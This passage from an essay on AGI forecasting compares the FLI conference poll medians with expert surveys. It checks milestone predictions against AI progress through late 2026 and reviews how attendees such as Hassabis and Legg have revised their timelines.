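If the Puerto Rico figure was 2055, it is much more in line with the surveys. It is later than the median of any of Müller and Bostrom's groups and only six years earlier than the 2016 result. It is also just one year earlier than 2056, which AI Impacts gives as the earliest median from any version of the 2016 question. Asilomar's 2047 would then be the unusual result, 14 years earlier than the figure from the AI authors who answered Walsh's survey later the same month.

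The formal surveys show no sign that the field as a whole moved towards earlier dates in those years, though none put the same question to the same population in both 2015 and 2017. The closest comparison is between Müller and Bostrom's group of most cited authors, who gave 2050 in 2013, and Walsh's AI authors, who answered the same question in 2017 and gave 2061. Walsh had thought recent advances might lead to an earlier date. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that the 49 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019 also moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant. If the FLI median did move eight years earlier between the two meetings, a change in who attended is a more likely explanation than a change of mind across the field.

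## What AI progress since 2017 shows about the forecasts

Nobody can yet judge whether the FLI medians of 2045, 2047 and 2055 were right, because those years are all still to come. Even arrival in 2028 would not show whether they were right, since a 50% year of 2045 leaves an even chance of an earlier date. The medians also don't show how surprising arrival in 2028 would be. For the 2016 AI Impacts survey, which had a later 50% year of 2061, Grace and colleagues reported a combined forecast of a 10% chance within nine years, or by 2025. That forecast put the chance of arrival by 2028 at only a little over 10%.

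But we can check whether AI progress was faster than comparable forecasts from the same period predicted, and whether people who attended the conferences have changed their minds.

### Milestones forecast in 2016

The 2016 survey is the best available substitute for the FLI polls. It took place between the two meetings, and its respondents estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, most worded precisely enough to check. Each milestone went to a random subset of respondents, so the samples were small, in one case only 24 people.

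| Milestone | 50% year given in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Translate most popular languages about as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Met, at roughly the expected time |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades | 2026 | Met by 2023 |
| Write fiction good enough for the New York Times best-seller list | 2049 | No clear case yet |
| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and think up the theorems | 2059 | Proofs in 2026; thinking up the theorems is less clear |
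| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Missed; not met by mid-2023 |

The largest error was in mathematics, where AI was producing proofs of the required standard more than thirty years before the 50% year. Later surveys were not much more accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median year for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem less than two years after the survey.

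Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the 2016 milestones in June 2023 and gave a much kinder verdict. AI had reached six of them earlier than the respondents expected, and six were late. The only result outside the respondents' 90% range was that AI still couldn't beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds. Alexander concluded that the experts had got the pace of progress "just right". For example, he says respondents expected AI to write a school essay in 2023, the year it happened, but the published paper gives 2026. Alexander apparently used only the answers of people who had to name a year, while Grace and colleagues combined them with the answers of people who had to give probabilities for fixed years. Mathematics results since then have also made the split between early and late milestones uneven.

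Alexander had doubts about the verdict even in 2023. When AI Impacts asked the same questions in the summer of 2022, respondents did very badly. They didn't expect AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, but a program had reached that standard in 2019. About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five more milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. The tasks they thought AI would master soonest also had almost no correlation with the ones it did master soonest.

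One explanation Alexander considers is Platt's Law, the observation that forecasters always put transformative AI about thirty years away. Thirty years sounds hopeful without committing anyone to a particular line of research, and most forecasters will have retired by then. Respondents who think this way will give later dates as time passes. Alexander found that the typical milestone forecast moved three years later between 2016 and 2022, half the shift expected if respondents had always put the milestones the same number of years away.

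If the Puerto Rico median was 2045, the median forecast was thirty years away at both FLI conferences, as Platt's Law predicts. If it was 2055, the wait fell from forty years to thirty, and the first poll does not fit the law.

AI was early or roughly on time at the language and mathematics tasks in the table and late at folding laundry. Tegmark's definition of human-level AI covers only cognitive tasks. If the FLI attendees had something like it in mind, these results suggest that their medians are more likely to prove too late than too early. The evidence is weak, because a single very hard cognitive task could still delay human-level AI.

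### What AI can do in late 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had generated a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. This Millennium Prize problem is about whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

AI also does a growing share of research on AI itself. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's November figures. In October, its agents completed without human help an estimated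 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for watching over training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise does not measure improvement in the agents alone.

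Some people think human-level AI has already arrived. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. It also notes that the proposed Navier–Stokes proof came from a more capable model than Astra. Under a definition like Tegmark's, which requires one system to do everything, achievements spread across several systems don't count as AGI.

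AI now clearly meets the "any cognitive task" standard for answering factual questions, writing essays and proving many kinds of theorem. It also meets the standard for much of programming, though OpenAI's figures show that its performance there is uneven.

How well AI can learn in unfamiliar situations is disputed. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts AI agents in game-like environments without instructions and leaves them to work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from earlier steps available. It also needed fewer actions than the typical human participant on 96% of levels. The testers still say they are not claiming that Astra is AGI. In Information Age (2026), Toby Walsh, who ran the January 2017 survey of AI and robotics experts, says that the benchmark covers only a specific part of general intelligence and that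 there may never be a single test for all of it.

Other abilities have had less testing. A Google DeepMind paper co-authored by Shane Legg divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and proposes testing AI on each (Fortune, March 2026). Good results in mathematics are weak evidence of ability in several of these. It is also unclear how well AI can judge what is worth doing, since OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

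Robots remain well behind people at varied manual work such as housework, which matters for the AI Impacts definition but hardly for Tegmark's.

### What people from the meetings say now

Only public statements can show how attendees' views have changed. In one respect these statements understate how much somebody has changed their mind, because time passing without human-level AI should by itself push a forecast later. Suppose someone in 2015 gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by 2045. If it has not arrived by the end of 2026 and the person has learned nothing else, they should rescale the remaining 90% to 100%. Their new 50% year is then the year by which the old forecast reached 55% (10% plus half of 90%), which is some time after 2045. An attendee whose 50% year has instead moved from 2045 to 2030 has been persuaded by a good deal of other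 evidence.

Demis Hassabis, who attended both meetings, is one of those who have moved their forecasts earlier. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that in October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years. He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, which is close to Tegmark's definition. But most people would fall far short of passing his proposed "Einstein Test", which requires an AI trained only on what was known in 1911 to come up with general relativity. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) adds that Google DeepMind still has several technical limitations to overcome.

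Legg, another founder of DeepMind who attended both meetings, said in November 2026 that the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 was over 50%. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* defines minimal AGI as able to do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, a lower bar than the one in *Life 3.0*. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as new scientific theories. Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, or roughly 2031 to 2034 counting from 2028, which is still more than a decade before either Puerto Rico median. He had not changed his mind, however, since he had already given 2028 as a 50% year in a 2011 interview.

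Tegmark has said in interviews that, a few years before ChatGPT, most of his colleagues thought AI that could master human language was decades away. This fits the polls, but it is a recollection and concerns language rather than every cognitive task.

The sceptics who joined the second meeting have changed their views less. Yann LeCun still argues that larger language models will not lead to human-level AI, and he left Meta to start a company that takes a different approach. Andrew Ng praises the pace of progress but still warns that inflated expectations could end in a bust. He has proposed a stricter test of AGI, in which a judge designs the tasks and doesn't reveal them in advance, so that developers can't prepare for them.

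These few people can't represent everyone at the meetings. Hassabis and Legg help run a company that is trying to build AGI, so they have unusually good information and also a reason to sound confident. Most other attendees have no recent forecast on record to compare with an earlier one.

### How recent forecasts have done

Forecasts made since 2025 are easier to score, because many gave numbers for the end of that year or the next. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

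Todd, who was more bullish than most, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July.

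Part of the reason is that progress sped up while people were making these forecasts. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and it found that the best score rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. In early 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that the faster pace would last, and Todd's forecasts often assumed a pace between the two.

At least one well-known forecast instead predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment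 by now. The errors Todd found therefore mainly concern AI's test performance and spending on AI, and they don't show that forecasts of human-level AI are too late by a similar margin.

### Why some forecasters still expect mid-century

In spring 2026, the LEAP panel's median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, about twenty years later than Hassabis's dates. The panel's definition of AGI explains part of the gap. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. An AI that excelled at law, programming and mathematics but was poor at social work would not qualify.

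There are also reasons to expect progress to slow. AI companies have raised performance partly by using far more computing power for training, and they cannot keep multiplying it at the same rate. The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning by the same factor as companies already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo, whose forecasts are among the earliest, also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, although better training methods or AI that automates research could make up for this.

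The panel's forecasts predate GPT-6 Astra and the autumn's mathematical results. The panel's median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability would be one that takes a person 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result already close to that forecast, 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

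Even so, the panel did not expect progress to stall soon. Its experts gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with the same reliability by 2030, and superforecasters said 2028. They differ from Hassabis mostly over how long AI will then take to do every other kind of cognitive work, which software benchmarks don't measure.
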